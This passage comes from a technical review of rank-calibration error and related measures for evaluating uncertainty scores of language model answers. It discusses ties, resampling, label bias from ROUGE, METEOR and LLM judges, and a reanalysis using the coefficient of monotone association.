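The last two rows could arise if a program used the boundaries between groups to assign answers, which would put all tied answers in the same group. Huang and colleagues set the averages of an empty group to zero, so the full group ranks first by correctness and last by uncertainty, and the gap is 1. With a confidence score, the full group ranks first by both correctness and confidence, so the gap is 0.

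Partial ties also raise the estimate. If tied answers completely fill k of the B groups and the order is otherwise right, the estimate under the published procedure is k(k − 1)/(2B(B − 1)). With 20 groups, a tie that covers 30% of the answers gives 0.04, and one that covers half gives 0.12.

Such ties occur among GPT-3.5's TriviaQA answers. Huang and colleagues list about 50 of these answers with their uncertainty percentiles, and more than 40 have an eccentricity percentile of 0.999. Without ties, only about 11 of the 11,322 answers could have that percentile, so many of the listed answers must share a score. Another answer has a percentile of 0.694, so the tie covers at most about 30% of all answers. The tie could account for no more than 0.04 of eccentricity's estimate of about 0.15, by the formula above.

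The highest estimate in the paper, 0.487 for GPT-3.5's stated confidence on Natural Questions, is close to the 0.50 of a constant score. Ties are also a possible explanation here, since the model might have given almost every answer the same rating, but the arithmetic doesn't fit well. An estimate of 0.50 requires every rating to be identical. If a few answers have lower ratings, the last group has a lower average than the other 19, which then share a rank of 18/19 instead of 1. The estimate drops to 0.450 if the last group is also the least accurate, and to 0.455 otherwise.

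If the few exceptions have higher ratings instead, the estimate can lie anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55, depending on the accuracy of the first group. To produce 0.487, that group would have to be about the eighth most accurate of the 20, and it would have to stay near that rank whenever the researchers resampled the data, because the reported standard deviation is only 0.005. Ties also don't easily explain why the estimate was 0.487 with three kinds of correctness label but 0.452 with a fourth, since ties depend only on the ratings.

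A mostly reversed order would fit these figures at least as well. Estimates near the full reversal's 0.53 vary little, because swapping groups within the more certain half, or within the less certain half, doesn't change a full reversal's estimate. But a mostly reversed order would mean that GPT-3.5 was usually less accurate when it stated higher confidence, which would be odd, given that the same prompt led to an estimate of about 0.18 on TriviaQA. The distribution of the ratings would help show which explanation is right, but the paper's text does not give it. A widely spread score unrelated to correctness is an unlikely explanation, since its estimate should be near 0.35.

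### Resampling and sample size

Huang and colleagues use the bootstrap to measure how much the estimates vary. They resample the original answers with replacement 20 times, compute the estimate each time, and report the mean and standard deviation. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the answers and repeats others.

The standard deviation reflects random variation but not the bias towards 0.35. Resampling probably increases that bias, because each resample adds noise to what was already in the original sample. The mean of 20 resamples is therefore likely to be somewhat too high for a well-ordered score.

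Huang and colleagues also count resamples as trials when they test whether one uncertainty method ranks significantly better than another. Resamples of the same answers are not independent, so this makes differences between methods look more certain than they are. Drawing 200 resamples instead of 20 would make the differences look even more certain without adding information.

Huang and colleagues also tested how the estimates depend on the amount of data by computing them for GPT-3.5 on 20%, 40%, 80% and 100% of TriviaQA, always with 20 groups. The results below label correctness with BERT similarity, a graded measure of how close an answer's meaning is to the reference's.

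| Score | 20% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.058 | 0.048 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.080 | 0.083 | 0.062 | 0.052 |
| Degree | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.129 |
| Eigenvalue | 0.152 | 0.154 | 0.151 | 0.133 |
| Eccentricity | 0.176 | 0.171 | 0.162 | 0.152 |
| Stated confidence | 0.254 | 0.211 | 0.203 | 0.182 |

They conclude that the estimates are fairly stable for moderately large datasets. The order of the methods hardly changes. Only the degree and eigenvalue scores swap places, and they are nearly equal throughout. The values are less stable. All six are lower with the full data than with 20% of it, and the two lowest fall by about a third. With ROUGE-L, a label based on word overlap, the estimate for semantic entropy falls even more, from 0.098 to 0.059.

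Noise would produce this pattern. If a score's accuracy falls steadily from 100% to 0%, so that neighbouring groups differ by five percentage points, two neighbouring groups in the middle of the range come out in the wrong order about 5% of the time with the full 566 answers per group. This rises to 23% with 20% of the data, which gives 113 answers per group. Noise may not explain everything, because the degree score's estimate barely changed as the share of data used rose to 80%, and then dropped from 0.153 to 0.129. That drop is only slightly larger than the standard deviations of the two estimates, though.

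Even the smallest subset had 2,264 answers, more than twice as many as Meadow, so the test provides little evidence about how reliable the Meadow estimates are. It also suggests that part of any difference in RCE between Meadow and TriviaQA comes from their sizes. A researcher could remove that part by drawing samples of the same size from both.

### Later theory and rankECE

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do a thorough statistical analysis of their estimator. Later work doesn't seem to have supplied one, but *Assessing Monotone Dependence* provides one for a competing measure, the coefficient of monotone association (CMA). Its estimate uses individual answers, so there is no B to choose. Tied answers share the average of the positions they occupy, so the result does not depend on how a program breaks ties.

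The paper proves that the distribution of the estimated CMA approaches a normal distribution around the true value as the sample grows, and gives a formula for the variance. If the score is continuous and unrelated to the graded labels, and the labels have no ties, the estimate from n answers has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 0.008 with 3,600 answers. The RCE estimate for such a score has a standard deviation of about 0.05 at any sample size. The paper also provides a test of whether two uncertainty scores have the same CMA on the same answers. The test divides the difference between the two estimates by its standard error, which accounts for both estimates using the same labels. In simulations with continuous data, the test produced false alarms at about the intended rate even with 50 observations.

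RankECE, which Chatterjee and Barber introduced in 2026, approximates a version of ECE that squares the gap between confidence and accuracy. It is a different measure from rank-calibration error, despite the similar name. RankECE sorts answers by confidence and computes each answer's residual, which is the label (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus the confidence. It then multiplies the residuals of each pair of neighbours, adds up the products and divides by n. If two neighbours both have a confidence close to c and a true accuracy close to q, the expected product is about (q − c)², which is the squared calibration error at that point.

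The first section's example had confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, with the first, second and fourth answers right. The residuals, from the lowest confidence to the highest, are −0.5, 0.4, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Multiplying each residual by the next gives −0.20, −0.28, −0.14 and 0.02. These sum to −0.60, and dividing by the five answers gives an estimate of −0.12. An individual estimate can be negative, as here, but Chatterjee and Barber prove that its expected value lies between zero and the true squared error. They also show that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n unless the gap between accuracy and confidence fluctuates wildly. Their main results assume no ties, and an appendix extends them to tied predictions.

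RankECE was generally closer to the reference value than grouped estimates were, both on simulated data and on four classifiers that judged whether Amazon and Yelp reviews were positive. In the simulations, using 10 groups missed rapid changes in accuracy, while using groups of only 20 predictions each gave estimates that stayed too high even in large samples.

RankECE uses ranks only to find neighbours, so it cannot replace the RCE estimator. Like ECE, it needs confidences between 0 and 1 and changes when they are rescaled. Its method of multiplying neighbours' residuals also has no obvious extension to RCE. The product of two residuals can estimate a squared gap at one confidence level, but RCE depends on which of two distant levels has the higher expected correctness, which neighbouring answers cannot show.

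## How correctness labels affect the result

RCE is computed as if the correctness labels were right, but they contain errors. The labels usually come from a labelling function, a rule or program that compares each answer with a reference answer. Its mistakes can change an uncertainty score's RCE and how several scores rank by RCE.

### Where labels come from

| Labelling method | Typical error on a short factual answer | Typical error on a long answer |
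|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Rejects "$0.10" if the reference is "10 cents" | Rejects almost everything |
| Word overlap (ROUGE, METEOR) | Accepts a wrong name that shares a word with the right one | Rejects a right answer because of its extra words |
| Embedding similarity | Accepts a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another city | Misses a false detail in a text on the right topic |
| Language model as judge | Gives different verdicts in different runs | Favours longer answers or its own style |
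| Human raters | Disagree about partly right answers | Overlook errors |

Many researchers grade answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. The grade is usually F1, which is 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall). If the reference is "Roberta Flack", the answer "Roberta Flack" gets 1. "The singer who had a hit with that song was Roberta Flack" is also right, but it has 12 words, so its precision is 2/12 and its F1 is 0.29. The wrong answer "Roberta Kelly" gets 0.5.

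METEOR, another measure of word overlap, also depends on word order. Its original formula multiplies the grade by 1 − 0.5 × (runs/matched words)³, where a run is an unbroken series of matched words. A perfect one-word answer therefore gets 0.5, and a perfect two-word answer gets 0.94.

Embedding methods turn both texts into vectors and measure how close the vectors are. They can recognise a paraphrase, but they are not clearly better than word overlap. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared several labelling functions with GPT-4o mini's verdicts on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. ROUGE, a word-overlap method, separated accepted answers from rejected ones with an AUROC of 0.88, while BERTScore, an embedding method, reached 0.77.

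A language model judge reads the question, the reference and the answer, then gives a verdict or a grade. *MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin et al., 2025) cites earlier findings that automatic labels are sometimes only 85% accurate on popular benchmarks. It also shows that judges can disagree with each other and that one judge can change its verdict between runs.

*The Illusion of Progress* compared a judge and ROUGE-L with three human raters on 200 answers from Mistral 7B. The judge had an F1 of 0.83 against the human labels, and ROUGE-L had an F1 of 0.57. The researchers chose the sample to include a balanced number of cases where the two methods conflicted, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers.

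Human labels can be wrong too. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) compared the original human labels on two sets of summaries with verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini. Two people then reviewed the cases where the labels and verdicts conflicted. The reviewers often sided with the models, and agreed with each other 83% to 87% of the time. But the models had supplied reasons and marked the relevant passages, which may have swayed the reviewers. Because they reviewed only conflicting cases, they also couldn't find errors that the original raters and the models shared.

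### Right-or-wrong thresholds

AUROC requires right-or-wrong labels, so researchers with graded labels must choose a threshold above which an answer counts as right. Earlier studies used thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 for word overlap, and some tried values from 0.1 to 1.

The overlap threshold for counting an answer as correct can change which uncertainty score looks better. Suppose three answers have word overlaps of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. From least to most uncertain, one score ranks them 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and another ranks them 0.5, 0.9, 0.1. With a threshold of 0.8, only the first answer is correct, so the first score has an AUROC of 1 and the second has 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, the first two answers are correct, so the first score has an AUROC of 0.5 and the second has 1.

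Huang and colleagues found that the ranking of uncertainty scores can depend on the ROUGE-L threshold used to label answers as correct. For GPT-3.5's answers to TriviaQA, negative log-likelihood looked worse than the other scores at thresholds below 0.2 but was the best above 0.8. One possible reason is that, at a high threshold, only answers that nearly match the reference word for word count as correct. These tend to be short, and short answers tend to have a low negative log-likelihood. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem on CoQA, a benchmark of conversational questions, where one version of eccentricity could rank first or last depending on the threshold.

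Thresholds matter even more when many grades lie in the middle of the range, as on Meadow, where most of GPT-3.5's paper titles partly match the original.

RCE avoids the threshold by averaging the grades. In the example with three answers, both uncertainty scores put one neighbouring pair in the wrong order, so they have the same RCE. But averaging assumes that the grades measure correctness on a meaningful scale. A group where every answer has a word overlap of 0.5 counts the same as one where half the answers have 1 and half have 0. The answers in the first group might all be right but written as short sentences, or they might all be wrong names that share a word with the right ones.

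### Random errors

Suppose a labelling function reverses each right-or-wrong label with probability p, whatever the answer's uncertainty. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Natural Language Generation*, give the resulting AUROC as

AUROC with errors = AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

With p = 0.1, an AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.74. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive a more general formula, which simplifies to

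AUROC with errors = 0.5 + (AUROC − 0.5) × (r + w − 1)

where r is the share of "right" labels that are accurate and w is the share of "wrong" labels that are accurate. The two formulas agree if half of the answers are right. If 90% are right, random errors do more damage. With p = 0.1, the labelling function wrongly rejects 9% of all answers and correctly rejects another 9%, so half of its "wrong" labels are mistakes. An AUROC of 0.80 then falls to 0.65. All uncertainty methods move towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so with enough answers their ranking does not change.

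Random labelling errors have no effect on RCE as defined. If reg(u) is the true accuracy at uncertainty level u and each label is wrong with probability p, the expected share of answers labelled right is p + (1 − 2p) × reg(u). For any p below 1/2, this share rises with reg(u), so the uncertainty levels keep their order. The same argument works if right and wrong answers have different labelling error rates, provided the two rates add up to less than 1.

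Labelling errors do make the estimate from a sample less accurate. With p = 0.1, two groups whose true accuracies differ by five percentage points differ by only four in their labels. Neighbouring groups then swap places by chance more often, and this pushes the estimate towards 0.35, the average for a useless score with 20 groups.

A single run of a language-model judge also makes errors that by chance favour some methods over others. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the standard deviation of AUROC with one judge could reach 0.04, about as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and adding more helped less after about ten. They compute AUROC separately for each judge and average the results. For RCE, averaging the judges' labels first seems better, because it removes some of the noise before the groups are ranked. Averaging several noisy RCE estimates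 would keep each estimate's bias towards 0.35.

### Errors related to answer length

Labelling errors that correlate with the uncertainty score do not average out over many answers. Santilli and colleagues show that if a labelling function tends to mark wrong answers as correct when a method's uncertainty is low, and right answers as incorrect when its uncertainty is high, the method's AUROC is too high. If the correlation has the opposite sign, AUROC is too low. These errors can therefore change how methods rank.

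Answer length can cause such a correlation. Each extra token adds to the negative log-likelihood, and each extra word lowers the F1 version of ROUGE-L. Long answers therefore get higher uncertainty scores and lower correctness scores even when they are right, which makes the uncertainty score appear to predict errors better than it does.

To test this, Santilli and colleagues had Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Mistral-7B answer questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, each in one brief sentence. They applied eight uncertainty methods and seven labelling functions to the answers. Changing only the labelling function changed the ranking of the methods, and sequence probability, perplexity and trained classifiers moved most. Length alone, used as an uncertainty score, did well with labels based on word overlap or embeddings but came last with labels from language-model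 judges.

Human raters also labelled 450 of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, 150 from each benchmark except SQuAD, with four raters per answer. The judges that agreed best with the raters were Qwen2.5-72B and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether texts are consistent. ROUGE-L recall came next, with a threshold that required the whole reference to appear in the answer. Recall doesn't penalise extra words, but a model could exploit this by listing several guesses. The raters labelled only one model's answers, and Qwen2.5-72B might have favoured those answers because it is from the same family. AlignScore's similar result makes this possible bias less worrying.

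*The Illusion of Progress* reports larger effects. On Natural Questions, perplexity for Mistral 7B had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels but 0.584 with labels from GPT-4o mini. This is a drop of 31%, though the paper reports it as 45.9% because it divides by the lower value. Some methods scored higher with the GPT-4o mini labels, such as length-normalised entropy for Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 0.521 to 0.605. In another experiment, the researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers. Four repetitions raised an AUROC with ROUGE labels from 0.852 to 0.964 without adding any information to the answers.

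Length doesn't explain all of these results. Mistral's perplexity had a correlation of −0.42 with length, so labels that penalise long answers should have lowered its AUROC, but they raised it. There may be another shared bias, or a relationship with length that a linear correlation misses.

### How length bias enters RCE

RCE has the same problem because it ranks groups by their average labels. Suppose an uncertainty score depends only on length and the true accuracy is 60% at every length. The labelling function rejects all wrong answers, but it also rejects a larger share of the right ones as they get longer.

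| Group, from shortest to longest | True accuracy | Share of right answers accepted | Share of all answers labelled right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| 2 | 60% | 85% | 51% |
| 3 | 60% | 75% | 45% |
| 4 | 60% | 65% | 39% |
| 5 | 60% | 55% | 33% |

The last column falls steadily, so the estimated RCE is zero. With accurate labels, the groups would differ only by chance and the average estimate would be 0.40. An equally uninformative score that falls with length would put the groups in the reverse order and get an estimated RCE of 0.60.

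Even a small bias can have this effect. If the share of right answers accepted falls only from 95% to 91%, in steps of one percentage point, the last column falls from 57.0% to 54.6%. AUROC is then 0.51, barely better than a useless score's 0.50, but with enough answers the estimated RCE is still zero. Length bias is most likely to distort RCE when the true group accuracies are close together. If they differ greatly, a small bias cannot change the groups' order, so RCE is unaffected, though AUROC may shift.

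Huang and colleagues' results may contain an example. These are their RCE estimates for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA with two kinds of label:

| Score | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.038 | 0.146 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.059 | 0.209 |
| Degree | 0.126 | 0.131 |
| Eigenvalue | 0.129 | 0.131 |
| Eccentricity | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Stated confidence | 0.181 | 0.194 |

With METEOR, negative log-likelihood falls from first place to third and semantic entropy from second to last. Both use the probabilities of whole answers, which shrink with length. The other four scores don't use these probabilities, and they hardly change. METEOR gives a perfect one-word answer a much lower grade than a perfect two-word answer, so it could make the shortest and most certain answers seem less correct than they are. But this explanation is uncertain, because the same change of labels raised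 negative log-likelihood's RCE only from 0.034 to 0.046 on Natural Questions. The labels mattered even more for Llama-2 on SQuAD, where the RCE of negative log-likelihood was 0.072 with BERT similarity and 0.419 with METEOR.

### Questions with known answers

Liu and colleagues avoid labelling functions by using multiple-choice questions, whose right answers are already known. They ask the model each question without showing it the options, then insert each option as if the model had written it. One question asks what climate is generally described in terms of, and its options include "sand" and "local weather conditions". For scores based on token probabilities, they compute the probability the model gives each option. For graph scores, they sample 20 answers from the model, add one option to the graph, and calculate that option's degree or eccentricity.

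They tested 12 confidence scores on four models and five benchmarks. For Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge, the probability of the whole answer had an RCE of 0.032. On MedQA, which uses questions from medical exams, its RCE was 0.208 and its AUROC only 0.58. (The paper's printed formula for RCE has one inequality the wrong way round for confidence scores, but the low values for scores with a high AUROC suggest that the calculations were right.)

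Accurate labels don't solve the other problems with RCE. On CommonsenseQA, a degree score based on shared words had a higher AUROC than one based on entailment (0.766 against 0.737) but a much worse RCE (0.154 against 0.041). Ties may be the reason, because every option that shares no words with the sampled answers can get the same degree.

Liu and colleagues also compared their rankings with those from the usual approach on QASC, a benchmark of science questions, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. The rankings were nearly identical with a threshold of 0.9 for the judge's grades, but not with 0.5 or 0.7. This is weak support for the method, since nobody knows which threshold is right.

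The method is less realistic because the model might never have written some of the options, and a score that separates them from the right answer might still miss the model's own mistakes. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) describes the wrong options as plausible-sounding choices meant to test misunderstandings, but test writers usually have human misunderstandings in mind. The number of options also fixes the share of right answers, at 20% for five options, however good the model is. The method only works for scores assigned to individual answers, so Liu and colleagues could not include semantic entropy.

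Ielanskyi and colleagues keep the model's own answers but choose tasks that a program can check. They run unit tests on code from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of Python problems, and check whether texts written for the COLLIE benchmark meet stated constraints. These exact labels need neither a reference answer nor a threshold. However, the best uncertainty methods differed between tasks, so results on code may not apply to factual questions. On COLLIE, only the largest language-model judges, with a specially adapted prompt, ranked the uncertainty methods similarly to the exact labels.

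### Practical checks

For free-text answers, a researcher can check the labelling function against human labels on a random subsample. Overall agreement of 85% could come from harmless random errors or from errors concentrated among long answers, so it is more useful to compare the function's error rates across groups of rising uncertainty, separately for right and wrong answers. If 450 labelled answers are split into five equal groups and the error rate is about 15%, each group's rate has a standard error of about four percentage points. Differences of more than ten points between groups should then be visible, but smaller ones may not be, and splitting by correctness makes the check less precise.

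Using several labelling functions shows whether a ranking depends on one of them. Two versions of ROUGE tend to make the same mistakes, so researchers should use functions with different weaknesses, such as a language-model judge and ROUGE-L recall. They should choose the functions before seeing the results and report them all. When Ielanskyi and colleagues deliberately picked the labelling function that most favoured each method, perplexity's share of top-three places rose from 12.5% to 44.4%, and answer length's rose from 31.2% to 56.2%.

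To check whether length biases the labels, a researcher can use answer length as an uncertainty score. If its RCE is low with word-overlap labels but high with human labels, the word-overlap labels are probably biased. But length can also be a real sign of error. In *The Illusion of Progress*, wrong answers tended to be longer even by the judge's labels, and length alone had an AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral. A researcher can also compute RCE separately for answers of similar length. These sets are smaller than the full data, so a fair comparison needs random samples of the same size from the full data.

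## What measurements on language models show

In 2024, Huang and colleagues used RCE to compare six uncertainty scores on GPT-3.5-turbo and two 7-billion-parameter Meta models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-2-7b-chat. The chat version has extra training to follow instructions. All three models are now far behind the best ones, so the results are mostly useful for showing how RCE behaves on real answers.

On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the models answered from memory. On SQuAD, a reading test, the prompt included a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. Only GPT-3.5 wrote titles for Meadow, and only GPT-3.5 stated its confidence. The table gives the RCE estimates with ROUGE-L labels and 20 groups.

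| Model | Dataset | NLL | Semantic entropy | Degree | Eigenvalue | Eccentricity | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.151 | 0.181 |
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0.151 | 0.487 |
| GPT-3.5 | SQuAD | 0.037 | 0.100 | 0.270 | 0.269 | 0.222 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5 | Meadow | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.278 | 0.289 |
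| Llama-2-7b-chat | TriviaQA | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.141 | – |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Natural Questions | 0.167 | 0.060 | 0.053 | 0.057 | 0.198 | – |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | SQuAD | 0.052 | 0.127 | 0.177 | 0.143 | 0.239 | – |
| Llama-2-7b | TriviaQA | 0.206 | 0.051 | 0.026 | 0.033 | 0.305 | – |
| Llama-2-7b | Natural Questions | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.058 | 0.051 | 0.297 | – |
| Llama-2-7b | SQuAD | 0.187 | 0.332 | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.359 | – |

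For GPT-3.5, negative log-likelihood (NLL) has the lowest RCE on all four datasets. For the base Llama-2-7b model, it has the lowest on none, and on TriviaQA it ranks fourth of five measures, with an RCE eight times that of the degree score. For the chat version, NLL has the lowest RCE on TriviaQA and SQuAD but not on Natural Questions. The GPT-3.5 results are therefore a poor basis for choosing NLL for Llama-2-7b.

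Stated confidence isn't always the worst score, since it does better than all three graph scores on SQuAD. Eccentricity does poorly in almost every test. For Llama-2-7b, its relative calibration error ranges from 0.297 to 0.359, close to the 0.35 that a useless score gets on average.

### Temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, so a higher temperature gives more varied answers. The Llama results in the table used a temperature of 0.6, and the GPT-3.5 results used 1.0. Huang and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA at 0.5 and 1.5, again with ROUGE-L labels:

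| Temperature | NLL | Semantic entropy | Degree | Eigenvalue | Eccentricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.041 | 0.050 | 0.210 | 0.207 | 0.214 |
| 1.0 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.151 |
| 1.5 | 0.034 | 0.104 | 0.059 | 0.079 | 0.138 |

"Relative Calibration Error: Measuring Whether Uncertainty Tracks Correctness in Generated Text" concludes that RCE is stable across temperatures, citing the NLL column, but RCE changes with temperature in the other columns. As the temperature rises, the degree score's RCE falls by more than two thirds while semantic entropy's doubles, so their ranking reverses.

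The degree score probably improves at higher temperatures because GPT-3.5 gives nearly the same answer every time at a low temperature. The score measures disagreement between sampled answers, so when the answers barely differ, it would rank a large share of the questions almost arbitrarily.

### Critical difference diagrams

The order of the scores changes with the settings, so Huang and colleagues summarise it with critical difference diagrams. They rank the scores by RCE in each trial, with 1 for the lowest, and average the ranks over all trials. Each diagram places the scores on a line at their average ranks. A thick bar joins scores whose average ranks do not differ significantly.

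The diagram uses two statistical tests. The Friedman test checks whether the methods' ranks differ at all, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares two methods using their differences in each trial. For Llama-2-7b-chat on TriviaQA, NLL has an average rank of 1.04, so it came first in nearly every trial. A bar joins the degree and eigenvalue scores.

NLL had an average rank of 1.04, but its lead could be small. At a temperature of 0.6, its RCE was 0.024 and semantic entropy's was 0.034, a difference that would hardly matter to a user.

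The verdict on significance also depends on what counts as a trial. In the version of the diagram that Janez Demšar popularised in 2006, two of k methods differ significantly if their average ranks over N trials differ by more than

q √(k(k + 1)/(6N))

where q is 2.73 for five methods at the 5% level. With 20 trials, the required difference is 1.36 ranks. With 200 trials, it is 0.43. Counting resamples as trials, as Huang and colleagues do, therefore lowers the bar.

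Their evidence that the results hold for different correctness labels contains a slip. They give four RCE values for NLL with GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA (0.065, 0.054, 0.037 and 0.039) and describe them as close, but these values match their SQuAD results. On TriviaQA, the value with METEOR labels is nearly four times the other three.

### The coefficient of monotone association

*Assessing Monotone Dependence*, by Walz, Eberl and Gneiting (2025, revised 2026), offers an alternative to RCE. It extends AUROC to graded labels in two ways. One is the C index, an older measure from medical statistics. It is the share of answer pairs with different correctness in which the more correct answer has the lower uncertainty, with ties in uncertainty counting half. With right-or-wrong labels, the C index equals AUROC.

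The coefficient of monotone association (CMA) gives more weight to pairs that lie further apart in correctness:

CMA = Σ (difference in correctness rank × s) / Σ (difference in correctness rank)

The sums run over all pairs of answers that differ in correctness. The value of s is 1 if the more correct answer has lower uncertainty, 0 if it has higher uncertainty, and 1/2 if the uncertainties tie. Like AUROC, CMA ranges from 0 to 1 and is 1/2 for an uninformative score. The two are equal when answers are labeled only as right or wrong.

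One score in the previous section's example ranked three answers from least to most uncertain, and their word overlaps were 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, in that order. Only the pair 0.1 and 0.5 is in the wrong order, so the C index is 2/3. The overlaps 0.9 and 0.1 are two ranks apart, and the other two pairs are each one rank apart. Weighting each pair by this distance gives a CMA of (1 + 2)/(1 + 1 + 2) = 0.75.

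If neither variable has ties, CMA equals (ρ + 1)/2, where ρ is Spearman's correlation between confidence and correctness (the ordinary correlation computed on ranks). In the example ρ is 0.5, which again gives 0.75. Ties in the labels keep Spearman's correlation below 1 even when a continuous score gives every right answer less uncertainty than every wrong one. If half of the answers are right, the correlation in that case is 0.87, while CMA is 1.

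CMA also avoids the need to choose a correctness threshold. Walz, Eberl and Gneiting prove that, for continuous labels, CMA is a weighted average of the AUROC values at all possible thresholds. A threshold that labels a share α of the answers wrong has weight 6α(1 − α), so thresholds that label about half the answers wrong count most. In the three-answer example, AUROC was 1 with the higher threshold and 0.5 with the lower one, and CMA is their average, 0.75.

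Walz, Eberl and Gneiting slightly prefer CMA to the C index because it depends less on how finely the labels divide correctness. Suppose confidence and correctness follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.6. If the labels only split the answers at the median, both measures are 0.78. With continuous labels, CMA is 0.79 and the C index is 0.70. CMA's lower sensitivity to the labels is an advantage for text, where one labelling function may only mark answers right or wrong and another may grade them from 0 to 100.

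### The reanalysis of 180 configurations

Walz, Eberl and Gneiting applied CMA and RCE to Huang and colleagues' data. Their 180 configurations combined three models, three datasets (excluding Meadow), four kinds of label and five uncertainty scores (excluding stated confidence). *Assessing Monotone Dependence* plots CMA against RCE and describes the relationship as loose.

In the published tables, which score is best often depends on whether RCE or CMA is used to judge it. The tables cover 36 combinations of model, dataset and label. In 17 of them, counting one tie, the score with the lowest RCE also has the highest CMA. Chance would produce about seven such matches, but the two measures still disagree in the other 19 combinations. Semantic entropy has the highest CMA in ten combinations but never has the lowest RCE.

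RCE and CMA agree better on uncertainty scores that are nearly useless. For Llama-2-7b with ROUGE-L labels, eccentricity has a CMA close to 1/2 on all three datasets: 0.530 on Natural Questions, 0.528 on TriviaQA and 0.497 on SQuAD. NLL is also weak for this model on TriviaQA by both measures, with an RCE of 0.206 and a CMA of 0.547.

In most of the 36 combinations in the reanalysis, the score with the highest CMA is significantly better than the second-highest at the 1% level. However, the margin can be tiny. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA with METEOR labels, the degree score is significantly better than the eigenvalue score, although both have a CMA of 0.681 to three decimal places. The two scores order the answers almost identically, so the standard error of their difference is small enough for the test to detect a difference that no user would notice.

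Walz, Eberl and Gneiting also report that every CMA above 0.500 in their table is significantly above 1/2. This is surprising for the lowest of these values, 0.504 for eccentricity on SQuAD. With 10,570 answers and no ties, an uninformative score would have a standard deviation of about 0.005, which is larger than the 0.004 excess over 1/2. Ties in eccentricity could reduce the standard deviation, but they would have to cover nearly all the answers to make 0.504 significant.

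### Why the two measures disagree

The next table sets RCE and CMA side by side for TriviaQA with ROUGE-L labels.

| Model | Score | RCE (lower is better) | CMA (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | NLL | 0.038 | 0.783 |
| GPT-3.5 | Semantic entropy | 0.059 | 0.791 |
| GPT-3.5 | Degree | 0.126 | 0.780 |
| GPT-3.5 | Eigenvalue | 0.129 | 0.778 |
| GPT-3.5 | Eccentricity | 0.151 | 0.749 |
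| Llama-2-7b | Semantic entropy | 0.051 | 0.672 |

Among the GPT-3.5 rows, RCE varies fourfold, while CMA ranges only from 0.749 to 0.791. Semantic entropy on Llama-2-7b has a much better RCE than the degree score on GPT-3.5 (0.051 against 0.126) but a much worse CMA (0.672 against 0.780).

RCE uses only the order of the group averages, while CMA also reflects how far correctness falls and how much it varies among answers with similar uncertainty. Two invented scores with right-or-wrong labels show how this difference can produce such a reversal. Each has 20 groups of about 566 answers, as TriviaQA does.

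| Accuracy from the least to the most uncertain group | Typical RCE estimate | AUROC (equal to CMA) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% in the first 12 groups, then 80%, 70% and so on down to 10% | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| 70% in the first group, falling by two points per group to 32% | 0.04 | 0.63 |

The score in the first row separates a large set of good answers from progressively worse ones, so its AUROC is high. But its first 12 groups are equally accurate, so their order is random. When k of B groups are equally accurate and the rest are in the right order, the average estimate is (k² − 1)/(3B(B − 1)), which is 0.125 for 12 of 20 groups. The score in the second row has no such run of equally accurate groups, so only a few neighbouring groups swap places by chance. Its AUROC is low because even its most certain group contains 30% wrong answers.

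The degree score on GPT-3.5 probably resembles the first row. A flat stretch of 12 groups would give the same RCE, 0.126. The fall in RCE at higher temperatures is also consistent with this stretch shrinking as the sampled answers become more varied. This remains a guess without the accuracy of each group.

### SQuAD and the choice of label

The correctness label can change whether a score looks informative. For Llama-2-7b on SQuAD, the degree score has a CMA of 0.624 with BERT similarity, an embedding measure, but 0.453 with ROUGE-L. Under ROUGE-L, the answers that the degree score rates as more uncertain tend to be slightly better. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, all 120 CMA values are above 1/2.

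Walz, Eberl and Gneiting suggest that the format of SQuAD may be responsible. A model that has the passage in front of it can be unsure of an answer's wording as well as its content. The labels may also contribute. Huang and colleagues' printed formula for ROUGE divides the overlap by the length of the reference, so extra words in an answer cannot lower its grade. If their software used this formula, long answers could have both high uncertainty and high grades.

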